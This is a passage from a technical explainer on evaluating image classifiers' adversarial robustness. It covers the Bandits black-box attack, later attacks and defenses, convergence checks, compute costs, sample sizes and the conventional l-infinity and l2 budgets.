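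The other regularity, called the data prior, is that neighboring pixels tend to have similar derivatives. To measure it, Ilyas and colleagues divided the gradient into square tiles and replaced every entry with the average of its tile. For example, a 2 × 2 tile with derivatives 4, 3, 5 and 2 has an average of 3.5, and the cosine between the original and averaged tiles is 0.95. With derivatives 4, −3, 5 and −2, the average is 1 and the cosine is only 0.27. Across 5,000 ImageNet images, the cosine between the original and averaged gradients remained relatively high even for large tiles.

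Bandits divides the image into tiles of 6 × 6 pixels. In each query, it changes all the pixels in a tile by the same amount within each color channel. For a 299 × 299 color image, this leaves 50 × 50 × 3 = 7,500 values to estimate. With 100 directions, the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients rises from about 0.019 to √(100/7,500), or 0.115.

However, the cosine of 0.115 is measured against the tiled gradient. Multiplying it by the cosine between the tiled and full gradients gives the cosine with the full gradient. If the tiled and full gradients had a cosine of 0.5, the result would be 0.058, still three times as high as without tiles. Tiles of this size reduce the number of dimensions by a factor of about 36, which raises the cosine with the tiled gradient about sixfold, so they help as long as the cosine between the tiled and full gradients is above about 1/6. Larger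 tiles reduce the dimensions further, but the tiled gradient then resembles the full one less.

### The algorithm

The attack takes its name from bandit optimization, in which a player chooses an action in each round and learns only the loss from that action. The loss function may change between rounds, so the player keeps a record of what it learned in earlier rounds. In the Bandits attack, the action is a guess at the gradient, and the loss is low when the guess points the same way as the true gradient. The record is a latent vector v, with one number for each tile and color.

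With both priors, the attack goes as follows:

1. Set every entry of v to 0 and start from the original image, z = x.
2. Draw a random vector u of the same size as v, with Gaussian entries scaled so that its length is about 1.
3. Form v + ρu and v − ρu, where ρ sets how far the attack explores around v. Copy each number to all the pixels in its tile.
4. Query the model at z + τ(v + ρu) and z + τ(v − ρu), and call the two losses L₊ and L₋.
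5. Compute Δ = u · (L₊ − L₋)/(τρ), which points along u if moving that way raises the loss and along −u if it lowers it.
6. Use Δ to update v.
7. Copy v to the pixels and move the image a distance h along it. This step is h · v/‖v‖₂ for an l2 budget and h · sign(v) for an l-infinity budget.
8. Project the image onto the allowed set, as PGD does. Return to step 2 unless the model now misclassifies the image or the attack has reached its query limit.

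Each round queries two images to estimate the slope. These images may lie outside the perturbation budget, since only the image from step 8 has to be a valid adversarial example. The attack must also classify the current image to know when to stop, which would count as a third query for an attacker with a strict query limit.

Under l2, the update in step 6 is ordinary gradient ascent:

v ← v + ηΔ.

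In an example with two pixels and no tiles, suppose the gradient is (2, −5), η = 0.1 and v starts at (0, 0). If the first random direction is (0.6, −0.8), the slope along it is 5.2. The difference between the two losses is 2τρ × 5.2, and dividing it by τρ gives Δ = 10.4 × (0.6, −0.8), so v becomes (0.624, −0.832). If the next direction is (0.8, 0.6), the slope is −1.4 and v becomes (0.4, −1.0), which points exactly along the gradient. Two perpendicular directions are enough here because there are two dimensions.

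In this example, v has no effect on L₊ − L₋. The same is true for any loss that is close to linear near the image, because moving along v changes both losses equally. Each round then adds one NES measurement to a running total, which Bandits keeps between steps, whereas the NES attack discards its measurements after every step. If the gradient never changed, v would have a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with the tiled gradient after 1,000 rounds (2,000 queries). But the gradient changes as the attack alters the image, so older measurements become less accurate.

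Under l-infinity, Bandits keeps every entry of v between −1 and 1 with a rule called exponentiated gradients. It converts each entry to p = (v + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1, and updates it to

p ← p · exp(ηΔ) / [p · exp(ηΔ) + (1 − p) · exp(−ηΔ)].

The new entry of v is 2p − 1. Since v starts at 0, each entry equals tanh(η · S), where S is the sum of its past Δ values. With η = 100, two successive Δ values of 0.005 take the entry from 0 to 0.46 and then to 0.76. Further updates in the same direction bring it closer to 1 but never past it. The image step uses only the sign of each entry.

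Anyone implementing the attack from the paper has to correct its pseudocode. The sign of Δ is reversed, which would make the attack lower the loss. The pseudocode also moves the image before the first update, when v is still zero and has no direction. It omits the projection in the paper's equation for the attack, and the scaling in the paper's definition of the bandit loss, which gives each guess length 1 so that only its direction matters.

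### Settings

Ilyas and colleagues chose the settings for both attacks by a grid search, trying combinations of values on Inception v3.

| Setting | l-infinity | l2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bandits: learning rate for v (η) | 100 | 0.1 |
| Bandits: image step (h) | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Bandits: exploration (ρ) | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Bandits: probe length (τ) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Bandits: tile size | 6 × 6 pixels | 6 × 6 pixels |
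| NES: queries per step | 100 | 10 |
| NES: image step | 0.01 | 0.3 |

With 10,000 queries, Bandits can update the image 5,000 times under either norm, while NES can update it 100 times under l-infinity and 1,000 times under l2. The direction Bandits uses for these updates improves gradually.

The Bandits paper's lists of settings omit the perturbation budgets, but its single-step experiment used an l-infinity budget of 0.05. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) later ran the published Bandits code with its suggested settings, using budgets of 0.05 for l-infinity and 5 for l2, and compared the results with the original ones. These are therefore the most likely original budgets, though the l2 figure is less certain because the Bandits paper describes 4.0 as typical. With these budgets, Bandits could reach the edge of the allowed region in as few as 5 steps under l-infinity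 and 10 under l2, so a long run can spend most of its queries searching along that edge.

### Results on ImageNet

Ilyas and colleagues compared untargeted Bandits and NES attacks on 10,000 random ImageNet images, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the results for Inception v3. An attack's failure rate is the share of images for which it found no adversarial example within the limit.

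| Norm | Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries, all successes | Mean queries, images NES broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| l-infinity | Bandits, time prior only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| l-infinity | Bandits, both priors | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |
| l2 | NES | 34.4% | 2,938 | 2,938 |
| l2 | Bandits, time prior only | 30.4% | 2,690 | 2,421 |
| l2 | Bandits, both priors | 15.5% | 1,858 | 999 |

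The last column gives the fairer comparison of query counts. An attack that breaks more of the difficult images has a higher average query count over its successes, because those images take more queries. This is why Bandits with only the time prior seems slower than NES under l-infinity, although it used about 30% fewer queries on the images that NES broke.

The time prior alone almost halved the failure rate under l-infinity but lowered it by only four percentage points under l2. Adding tiles then cut the remaining failures by more than half under l-infinity and by about half under l2, so tiles account for most of the l2 improvement.

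The text of *Prior Convictions* overstates these results. It describes Bandits as "six and three times less failure-prone" than NES under l-infinity and l2, but the table's failure rates give ratios of 4.8 and 2.2. It also says Bandits was 2.5 and 5 times as query-efficient on the images that NES broke, but the table gives 2.5 and 2.9. The abstract's claim that the new attacks fail two to five times less often matches the table.

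Ilyas and colleagues also attacked two other networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16, without retuning the settings. They write that Bandits consistently did better than NES, but under l2 it failed more often than NES on VGG16. The next table shows the failure rates, and the rates Andriushchenko and colleagues obtained after fixing an error in the Bandits code.

| Norm | Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
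|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | NES | 22.2% | 10.4% | 10.5% |
| l-infinity | Bandits, original code | 4.6% | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| l-infinity | Bandits, corrected code | 3.4% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| l2 | NES | 34.4% | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| l2 | Bandits, original code | 15.5% | 9.7% | 17.2% |
| l2 | Bandits, corrected code | 9.8% | 6.8% | 10.2% |

Bandits' lower query count on VGG16 under l2 is also misleading. Bandits averaged 594 queries over its own successes, compared with 1,244 for NES. But on the images where NES succeeded, the paper reports an average of 1,219 for Bandits, almost the same as for NES. Given the two failure rates, that average could be this far above 594 only if it includes images on which Bandits failed.

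The networks were trained on standardized images, whose pixel values are shifted and rescaled by fixed amounts. The code skipped this step when it selected the images that a network classified correctly, so the attack was tested on the wrong set. Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed the error and tested Bandits on 1,000 images. The failure rate fell for every network and norm, and the mean number of queries fell in four of the six cases.

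With the corrected code, Bandits' failure rate on VGG16 under l2 is lower than the original figure for NES. But the two figures are not directly comparable, so it remains unclear which attack does better there. The code page by Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, *blackbox bandits*, shows that a single script runs both attacks. The error therefore probably affected the NES results too, and Andriushchenko and colleagues did not rerun NES.

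## How good a test is Bandits today?

Several later score-based attacks succeed on more images than Bandits does. The table shows results from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who allowed each attack 10,000 queries per image on ImageNet, with perturbation budgets of 0.05 for l-infinity and 5 for l2. The three figures in each cell are for Inception v3, ResNet-50 and VGG16. The Parsimonious row comes from Moon and colleagues' own paper, which covers only Inception v3.

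| Norm | Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | Bandits | 3.4%, 1.4%, 2.0% | 957, 727, 394 |
| l-infinity | Parsimonious | 1.5% | 722 |
| l-infinity | SignHunter | 1.0%, 0.1%, 0.3% | 471, 129, 95 |
| l-infinity | Square Attack | 0.3%, 0.0%, 0.0% | 197, 73, 31 |
| l2 | Bandits | 9.8%, 6.8%, 10.2% | 1,486, 939, 511 |
| l2 | SimBA | 35.5%, 12.7%, 7.9% | 651, 582, 452 |
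| l2 | Square Attack | 7.1%, 0.7%, 0.8% | 1,100, 616, 377 |

Parsimonious and SignHunter (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's attack) change every pixel value by the full l-infinity budget and search over the signs of the changes. SimBA tests one direction at a time and keeps the change if it helps. SimBA's low l2 query counts on the first two networks are misleading because it fails on many of the harder images. On the images that Bandits, SimBA and Square Attack all broke, Square Attack needed the fewest queries on average, and the other two each needed at least 1.5 times as many.

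Under l-infinity, Square Attack needs 5 to 13 times fewer queries than Bandits, and its use of squares explains only part of the gap. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tried a version that changes the same number of pixels at random positions, each with its own random sign. On ResNet-50 it succeeded on every image, with an average of 401 queries, compared with 727 for Bandits. Trying changes at the edge of the budget and keeping the ones that help therefore seems to work better than estimating a gradient first. Using squares with one sign per color channel cut the average to 73.

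### Does Bandits add anything after Square Attack?

Running Bandits after Square Attack lowers robust accuracy only if Bandits breaks images that Square Attack missed. In the l-infinity tests above, Square Attack missed 0.3% of images on one network and almost none on the other two, so Bandits can add almost nothing. Square Attack missed more images under l2, especially on Inception v3, so Bandits could add more there, but the published totals don't show whether the two attacks fail on the same images.

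The next comparison uses a model on which PGD does badly, Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. They trained it against l-infinity attacks, and Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it under l2. The table shows robust accuracy, with 10,000 queries for each black-box attack.

| l2 budget | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 100 starts | SignHunter | Bandits | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 95.9% | 80.1% | 16.7% |
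| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 94.9% | 32.4% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 93.8% | 12.5% | 0.6% |

At the two larger budgets, Bandits did slightly better than PGD with 100 random starts, although it had no access to gradients. Someone who had run PGD only once would have learned a lot from adding Bandits. But at a budget of 2.5, Square Attack already reduced accuracy to 2.4%, so adding Bandits could have lowered it by at most another 2.4 points. SignHunter is newer than Bandits but did far worse here, because it searches only the corners of a small l-infinity box inside the l2 budget. Bandits' advantage over SignHunter is mainly under l2.

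Andriushchenko and colleagues also attacked four networks trained with clean logit pairing or logit squeezing, two defenses that PGD with many restarts had already broken. Bandits left robust accuracies of 33.3% and 37.3% on the MNIST networks and 14.3% and 27.7% on the CIFAR-10 networks. Square Attack left 6.1% and 2.6% on MNIST and 0.2% and 7.2% on CIFAR-10. On both CIFAR-10 networks, even a single run of PGD lowered accuracy more than Bandits did.

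Other attacks also beat Bandits in a larger comparison. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 score-based attacks, including Bandits, with smaller budgets of 0.03 for l-infinity and 3 for l2. SignHunter did best overall among the attacks that estimate gradients, as Bandits does, and Square Attack was the best random search. MCG was the strongest attack of all, but it also uses substitute models that the attacker trains or downloads. It therefore tests a different threat model from Bandits, which assumes that the attacker has only the target's scores.

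A ranking of models based on Bandits alone could also be wrong, because the choice of attack can affect which model looks more robust. For most attacks in the benchmark, the newer ImageNet networks ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 were harder to attack than Inception v3, as measured by the average number of queries divided by the success rate. For Bandits and a few others, Inception v3 was about as hard to attack as the newer networks, or occasionally harder.

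### Adversarially trained models

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet models with an l-infinity budget of 4/255, but did not include Bandits. Nine were transfer attacks, which create adversarial examples on a substitute model and try them on the target. Two others, BASES and TREMBA, combine substitute models with queries. Only Square Attack and SignFlip relied on queries alone.

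Each of the 13 attacks succeeded on less than 17% of images against a ResNet-50 with ordinary adversarial training. For instance, TREMBA's success rate was 89.56% on a normally trained ResNet-50 but 3.56% on an adversarially trained one. The table compares black-box success rates with AutoAttack's on seven adversarially trained models. The last column gives the best result of any black-box attack other than Square Attack.

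| Model | AutoAttack | Square Attack | Next-best black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 4.60% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 4.29% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 3.79% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01% | 8.90% | 1.63% |
| Swin-B | 27.14% | 8.71% | 1.28% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 8.56% | 1.47% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.65% |

Square Attack succeeds only 32% to 41% as often as AutoAttack. A tester who ran only Square Attack on the ResNet-50 would conclude that about 84% of the correctly classified images were robust, but only 56% withstand AutoAttack. Bandits would probably overstate robustness even more, since it was weaker than Square Attack in every comparison above.

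The attacks that use substitute models had low success partly because their substitutes were not adversarially trained. When Djilani and colleagues ran BASES with adversarially trained substitutes, its success rate on Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, above Square Attack's 8.65%. The study is therefore good evidence that adversarial training makes black-box attacks harder, but weaker evidence of how well the best possible black-box attack would do against adversarially trained models.

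### Noise that hides the slope

A defender can also make Bandits fail without removing any adversarial examples. Bandits estimates the gradient from the difference in loss between two nearby queries, which is often small. Suppose the difference is 0.001 and the defense adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every loss it returns. The noise in the difference then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.01, or about 0.014, which is 14 times the true difference. The measured difference has the right sign with probability Φ(0.001/0.014), or about 53%.

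To get the right sign 95% of the time, the attacker would have to repeat each query about 540 times and average the results. Each pair would then take about 1,080 queries, so a limit of 10,000 would allow nine updates instead of 5,000. But noise of 0.01 would almost never change the label of an ordinary image, because few images are that close to a decision boundary.

Bandits does some averaging anyway, because its latent vector v adds up measurements from many rounds. Take the earlier example, where the gradient never changes. If the typical size of the true difference is 0.001, this noise would lower v's cosine similarity with the gradient after 1,000 rounds from 0.34 to about 0.026. A step along v would then raise the loss only about a thirteenth as much as it would without the noise.

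Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, reported that adding a little noise to the input neutralizes most query attacks with almost no loss of accuracy. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, found that small noise isn't always enough. The defense's effectiveness depends on the ratio of its noise to the random changes that the attacker makes when probing the model. When the two were equal, at 0.01, the NES attack still succeeded on nearly every image.

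In their theory, the upper bound on the number of queries an attack needs grows with (α + 0.71)², where α is this ratio. Compared with no noise, the bound is about 6 times as high at α = 1 and 65 times as high at α = 5. The bound fits the experiments, but it doesn't guarantee the defender any protection, because an attack may need fewer queries than an upper bound.

The first of the attacker's two obvious counter-measures is to probe further from the current image. If the loss were linear, a probe ten times as long in the example above would raise the true difference to 0.01, and the sign would be right 76% of the time. But the loss is not linear, so longer probes measure the slope less accurately. When Qin and colleagues raised the size of the attacker's random changes from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet, the failure rate under l-infinity rose from 5.1% to 22.8% for NES and from 5.0% to 25.7%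 for Bandits.

The other counter-measure is to repeat each query and average the answers, as EoT does with gradients. Qin and colleagues conclude that this has limited effect against their defense. Averaging uses extra queries, and averaging over input noise gives the attacker the mean loss of many noisy copies of the image, which can differ from the loss of the image itself. Averaging has worked better against some other randomized defenses, as in the *Random Logit Scaling* experiments described earlier.

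Qin and colleagues also report that their noise raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained model under Square Attack by up to 23.1%. An improvement like this shows that the attack has become harder, but not that fewer adversarial examples exist. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) found randomized defenses more resistant to query attacks than other kinds, and the same caution applies to that result. Noise would produce it even without moving the model's decision boundaries.

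### Rounded and reshaped scores

Rounding also hides small differences. If a service rounds probabilities to two decimal places, two values that differ by 0.001 round to different numbers only about one time in ten. When they do, the difference has the right sign, so rounding wastes queries but doesn't send the attacker in the wrong direction. Repeating a query doesn't help, because the answer is always the same, but a longer probe does. Rounding is most effective when the model is very confident, since every probability above 0.995 becomes 1.00 and the attacker may see no change near the original image.

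A defense can also change the scores to mislead score-based attacks. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposes doing this by adjusting the logits after the network has computed them, while preserving accuracy. Suppose, for example, that a defense reverses the order of all margins between 2 and 3 by returning 5 − m instead of the true margin m. If an attack lowers the true margin from 2.6 to 2.5, the returned margin rises from 2.4 to 2.5, so the attack rejects a change that was helping. The label stays the same. Averaging can't correct this, because the defense has no random component.

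Zheng and colleagues compared Chen and colleagues' defense with random noise and adversarial training, using targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries. Noise mainly increased the number of queries that successful attacks needed. Adversarial training left that number about the same, but far fewer attacks succeeded. Chen and colleagues' defense also lowered the success rate markedly, although it changes only the reported scores. MCG, an attack that uses substitute models, was affected least. Its success rate fell by only 10% to 15% compared with an undefended ResNet-50.

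Reshaping the scores does not affect an attack that uses only the winning label, and a score-based attacker who knows the reshaping rule can try to undo it. In the example, subtracting the returned margin from 5 recovers the true margin. Newer defenses, such as *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), are designed to resist score-based attacks that adapt to the defense.

### Detecting repeated queries

A Bandits run submits thousands of nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do. Qin and colleagues describe earlier defenses that store past queries and look for new ones that closely resemble them. A service could then block the account or return false scores. But the attacker can spread the queries over a long period, which forces the defender to store and search a much longer history.

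Detecting series of similar queries may help protect a real service, but it doesn't change how the model classifies any image. An attacker who finds an adversarial example on a substitute model needs to submit it only once, so there is no series to detect.

### What a failed Bandits run supports

*Dashed Line Defense* counts a query attack as failed when it uses all its permitted queries without finding an adversarial example. A failed Bandits run shows little more than that Bandits found no adversarial example within set limits, such as an l-infinity budget of 0.05 and 10,000 queries. At the commercial price mentioned earlier, the attacker would have spent $24 on that image. The result may matter to a company that sells access to a model, as long as it also considers attackers who use Square Attack or a substitute.

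A tester can learn about the model itself by repeating the run with any added noise, rounding, score reshaping and query detection switched off. If Bandits then succeeds, those measures were blocking the attack without removing the adversarial examples. If it still fails, the image may be harder to attack than most. Zheng and colleagues found that images on which query attacks failed or needed many queries tended to lie far from the decision boundary. But they also note that PGD can succeed on images where NES fails, even on an undefended network, because PGD computes the gradient that NES estimates. Bandits also estimates the gradient, so a failed Bandits attack can't replace a white-box test.

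## How many iterations, restarts and queries are enough?

An attack has run long enough when running it longer breaks no more images. To check this, Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the attack succeeds more often. They also recommend plotting success against the number of steps, trying other step sizes and starting from a random point. If a report says only "PGD with 20 steps", readers can't tell whether 40 steps would have given a lower robust accuracy.

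### Why the attacker gets as much time as needed

Carlini and colleagues ask defenders to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary, who takes as long as necessary to find the best attack. Athalye and colleagues argue that artificially limiting an attacker's computation, for example to fewer than several thousand steps, is not meaningful. Making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defense more robust. They ran their own attacks to convergence, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps. Attacks with BPDA often needed more steps because each step follows a slightly inaccurate gradient.

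Unlike a limit on iterations or restarts, a query limit can be part of the threat model if the defender states it and enforces it. A white-box attacker computes gradients on their own machine, where the defender can't interfere, but a black-box attacker has to use the defender's service, where the defender can count queries, charge for them or refuse them. Without a stated and enforced limit, a budget of 10,000 queries is just the tester's choice of when to stop.

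### Drawing the curve

A convergence curve shows robust accuracy at, for example, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 steps. The tester should use the same images throughout and keep every adversarial example found, so that the curve never rises. With fixed-step PGD, one run of 400 steps gives all five points. APGD needs a separate run for each point because its step sizes depend on the total number of steps.

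If 1,000 images have survived so far and doubling the steps breaks none of them, the true share of such images that would break could still be as high as 0.3%. At that share, the chance of seeing no breaks in 1,000 images is (1 − 0.003)^1000, or about 5%.

### A curve can level off too high

The larger problem is that an attack can stop improving before it has found all the adversarial examples. In the 1,000-step runs by Croce and Hein described earlier, fixed-step PGD would have passed the doubling check because it leveled off early, but APGD almost always reduced robust accuracy further.

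Croce and Hein's comparison of step sizes shows how large the error can be. The table gives robust accuracy after five 100-step runs per image on the cross-entropy loss, alongside AutoAttack's result.

| Model | PGD, step ε/10 | PGD, step ε/4 | PGD, step 2ε | APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% | 44.04% |
| Wong and colleagues, MNIST | 87.16% | 87.40% | 90.19% | 84.74% | 82.93% |
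| Mustafa and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 4.48% | 0.28% |
| Zhang and Wang, CIFAR-10 | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% | 36.64% |

On Zhang and Wang's model, the two smaller step sizes both overestimate accuracy by about 30 points, even though their results agree to within 0.6 points and so appear to have converged. The error comes mainly from the loss function, since targeted APGD on the DLR loss lowers accuracy to 37.29% with at most 900 steps. Once a curve is flat, the tester should change the loss, the target class or the whole attack before concluding that the model is robust.

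### Matching the step size to the number of steps

Under l-infinity, a random start can put a pixel value anywhere in a range 2ε wide, so its distance from a given edge is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2ε. Since N steps of size α cover at most Nα, the share of pixel values that can reach that edge is Nα/2ε, up to a maximum of 100%. Ten steps of ε/10 let only half of them get there. Twenty steps of ε/4 have a total length of 5ε, enough to cross the range two and a half times. (Very dark and very bright pixels have a narrower range, because their values must stay between 0 and 1.)

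A convergence check should include a run that both doubles the number of steps and halves the step size. More steps of the same size let the attack move farther but don't make its search finer, while smaller steps need a higher count to cover the same distance. If the original run used 20 steps of ε/4, the tester could try 40 steps of ε/4 and 40 steps of ε/8. If only the run with ε/8 steps succeeds on more images than the original run, the original steps were probably too large.

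### When restarts help more than steps

If a run from a random starting point breaks a particular image with probability p, then at least one of R independent runs breaks it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^R. For p = 5%, this probability is 64% with 20 runs and 99.4% with 100 runs. Restarts don't help if no starting point leads to an adversarial example.

In Croce and Hein's results for 25 CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255, running APGD on cross-entropy five times instead of once, with 100 steps per run, lowered robust accuracy by a median of 0.30 points. The drop was more than one point on eight models. AutoAttack's result was more than 10 points below the published figure for all eight, but for only one of the other 17. A clear drop from a few restarts is therefore a sign that the attack works poorly on that model and that even the lower figure may be much too high.

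Restarts helped more on MNIST, where the median drop across nine models was 1.07 points. They can matter even more under l2. Using 100 starts instead of one lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network under l2 PGD from 57.6% to 12.7%.

The loss at the end of each run helps to show where extra effort should go:

- If the loss is still rising at the last step, add steps.
- If it has leveled off but different starting points end at different losses, add restarts.
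- If all the runs end at about the same loss and the label holds, try another loss, target class or attack.

A better attack can reach nearly the same result with far less computation. Chongli Qin and colleagues (2019) evaluated their own CIFAR-10 model with the 180 restarts of 200 steps mentioned earlier, or up to 36,000 gradient steps per image, and measured 52.81% robust accuracy. According to Croce and Hein, targeted APGD left 52.85% with at most 900 steps, a fortieth of that maximum. The difference in accuracy is equivalent to 4 images in 10,000.

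### Where the usual step counts come from

Most of the usual step counts began as settings for particular experiments. Kurakin and colleagues used 10 steps, based on a rule for a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST. Small numbers suit training because each step adds computation, but testers can use many more. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), for example, tested its defense with both 20 and 100 steps, and AutoAttack uses 100 in each gradient-based run.

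Testing a model with the attack used to train it is risky, because the model may have adapted to that attack. Carlini and colleagues warn against this even when the attack seems to be the strongest available. One example is thermometer encoding, a defense that replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. Its developers trained a model with 7 steps of an attack designed for this encoding, and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the same kind of attack. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure, then reduced the accuracy to 30% with BPDA.

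### Query limits

Ilyas and colleagues set the 10,000-query limit for Bandits in their original experiments, and later comparisons used it too. The average number of queries doesn't show whether this limit was high enough. Bandits averaged 1,858 queries per success under l2 on Inception v3, which is possible even if over a third of the successes took more than 5,000. A tester should report the failure rate at several limits, such as 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 queries.

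Random search can also need restarts. Croce and Hein's standard run of Square Attack, with 5,000 queries, left 20.44% robust accuracy on k-winners-take-all, the defense with the jagged loss surface. With 10 restarts and a limit of 10,000 queries, robust accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. That is within sampling error of the 7.40% that RobustBench's maintainers later got with 30 restarts.

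### What the tests cost

The next table gives the most work each test can require for one image. A gradient counts as two passes, one forward and one backward, and a query as one forward pass. This assumes that both kinds of pass take the same time. The last column is based on a speed of 10,000 passes per second, but real speeds vary widely with the network and hardware.

| Test | Maximum work per image | Passes | Time for 10,000 images |
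|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 gradients | 40 | 40 seconds |
| PGD, 100 steps, 10 restarts | 1,000 gradients | 2,000 | 33 minutes |
| EoT-PGD, 100 steps, 20 draws | 2,000 gradients | 4,000 | 67 minutes |
| AutoAttack | 1,900 gradient steps, 5,000 queries | 8,800 | 2.4 hours |
| Bandits | 10,000 queries | 10,000 | 2.8 hours |
| AutoAttack for randomized defenses | 4,000 gradients, 20,000 queries | 28,000 | 7.8 hours |
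| Chongli Qin and colleagues' evaluation | 36,000 gradients | 72,000 | 20 hours |

The figure for standard AutoAttack is slightly low, because a step of FAB takes more work than a step of APGD.

AutoAttack usually needs much less computation than its maximum, because it skips the remaining attacks on images it has already broken. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 12.86% of the test images before any attack, and the first APGD run breaks another 42.39%. Only the remaining 44.75% go on to the other attacks, so the average is at most about 890 gradient steps and 2,240 queries per test image. A model with no robustness would need almost no computation beyond the first run.

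### How many test images?

Robust accuracy p, measured as a fraction of n images, has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of the time, the measured accuracy is within 1.96 standard errors of what the same attack would give on an unlimited supply of similar images. The table shows this margin in percentage points.

| Test images | p = 50% | p = 70% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±2.8 | ±1.9 |
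| 2,500 | ±2.0 | ±1.8 | ±1.2 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | ±0.9 | ±0.6 |

Using more images reduces sampling error but does not correct for a weak attack, which always overestimates robust accuracy. On Zhang and Wang's model, PGD with steps of ε/4 gave a robust accuracy of 66.79% on the full test set, with a margin of ±0.9 points, when the true value was at most about 37%. AutoAttack on 1,000 images would have had a margin of ±3 points and still shown that 66.79% was far too high. When computing time is short, it is therefore usually better to use fewer images than a weaker attack.

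Comparing two models on the same images is more precise than the table suggests, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. If the models disagree on a share d of the n images and have similar accuracies, the margin of error for the difference is about 1.96 × √(d/n). With 2,500 images and disagreement on 5% of them, the margin is about ±0.9 percentage points.

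### Shortcuts in recent papers

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used the reduced AutoAttack mentioned earlier (40 steps and no FAB) and tested on only a fixed subset of 2,500 CIFAR images, a quarter of the total. It cites limited computing resources and argues that attacks usually succeed on vulnerable images within a few steps, while extra steps rarely break the robust ones. It concedes that the shorter attack misses some borderline images, but argues that comparisons are still fair because every model is tested with the same settings.

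The paper reports that its new classification layer raises robust accuracy by 1.6 to 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.4 to 1.8 points on CIFAR-100. The smallest gain is 10 images out of 2,500, which would be statistically distinguishable from zero only if the two models' results differed on fewer than about 1% of the images. The larger gains are well beyond the likely sampling error.

The same attack settings can also overestimate the robustness of the original and modified models by different amounts. The paper explains that the new layer makes gradients less reliable, so cutting the number of steps could inflate the modified models' accuracies more than the originals'. The paper partly addresses this by also attacking smoother substitutes for the layer. It can compare its accuracies with the RobustBench leaderboard only for the original models, because the modified ones aren't listed there.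 Rerunning both versions with 100 and 200 steps would test directly whether the gap between them depends on the number of steps.

The August 2026 study *Geometry Is Not Robustness* used a weaker test, PGD with 20 steps of ε/4 and three restarts, on a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. It cited a plateau in the average loss as evidence that 20 steps were enough. But an average can look flat while a few images are still crossing the decision boundary, and Croce and Hein's runs show that fixed-step PGD can level off too early. The study also trained its two robust models with 20-step PGD at the same relative step size and left AutoAttack to future work.

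The study recorded the step at which each image was first misclassified, which is more useful for checking convergence than the average loss. The running total of these failures gives the robust accuracy at each step. If images were still failing at steps 18, 19 and 20, the attack needed more steps. The published chart doesn't show whether this happened for the more robust model, because the peak at the last step appears to combine images that failed there with images that survived the whole attack.

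## How are the l-infinity and l2 budgets chosen?

Testers mostly choose budgets by convention. For CIFAR-10, the usual budgets are 8/255 under l-infinity and 0.5 under l2. For ImageNet, they are 4/255 and 3, and for MNIST the usual l-infinity budget is 0.3. A model's true robust accuracy can fall but not rise as the budget grows, so a reported accuracy can't be interpreted without its budget.

### Where the usual values come from

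Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 for MNIST. Later, in 2017, Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and invited other researchers to attack the resulting networks. Anyone who attacked these networks or compared a new defense with them needed the same budgets, which probably did much to make the two values standard.

The other values took longer to settle. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) used an l-infinity budget of 4/255 and an l2 budget of 0.314 for CIFAR-10. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) called an l2 budget of 0.5 "relatively standard" for CIFAR-10, and scaled it up for larger images roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of pixel values. An ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colors has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, so the rule gives 7 × 0.5 = 3.5. The paper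 used 3.5 for a reduced version of ImageNet and 3 for the full dataset. Its aim was to generate images, and doubling the CIFAR-10 budget made almost no difference to the results, so there was little reason to look for a better value.

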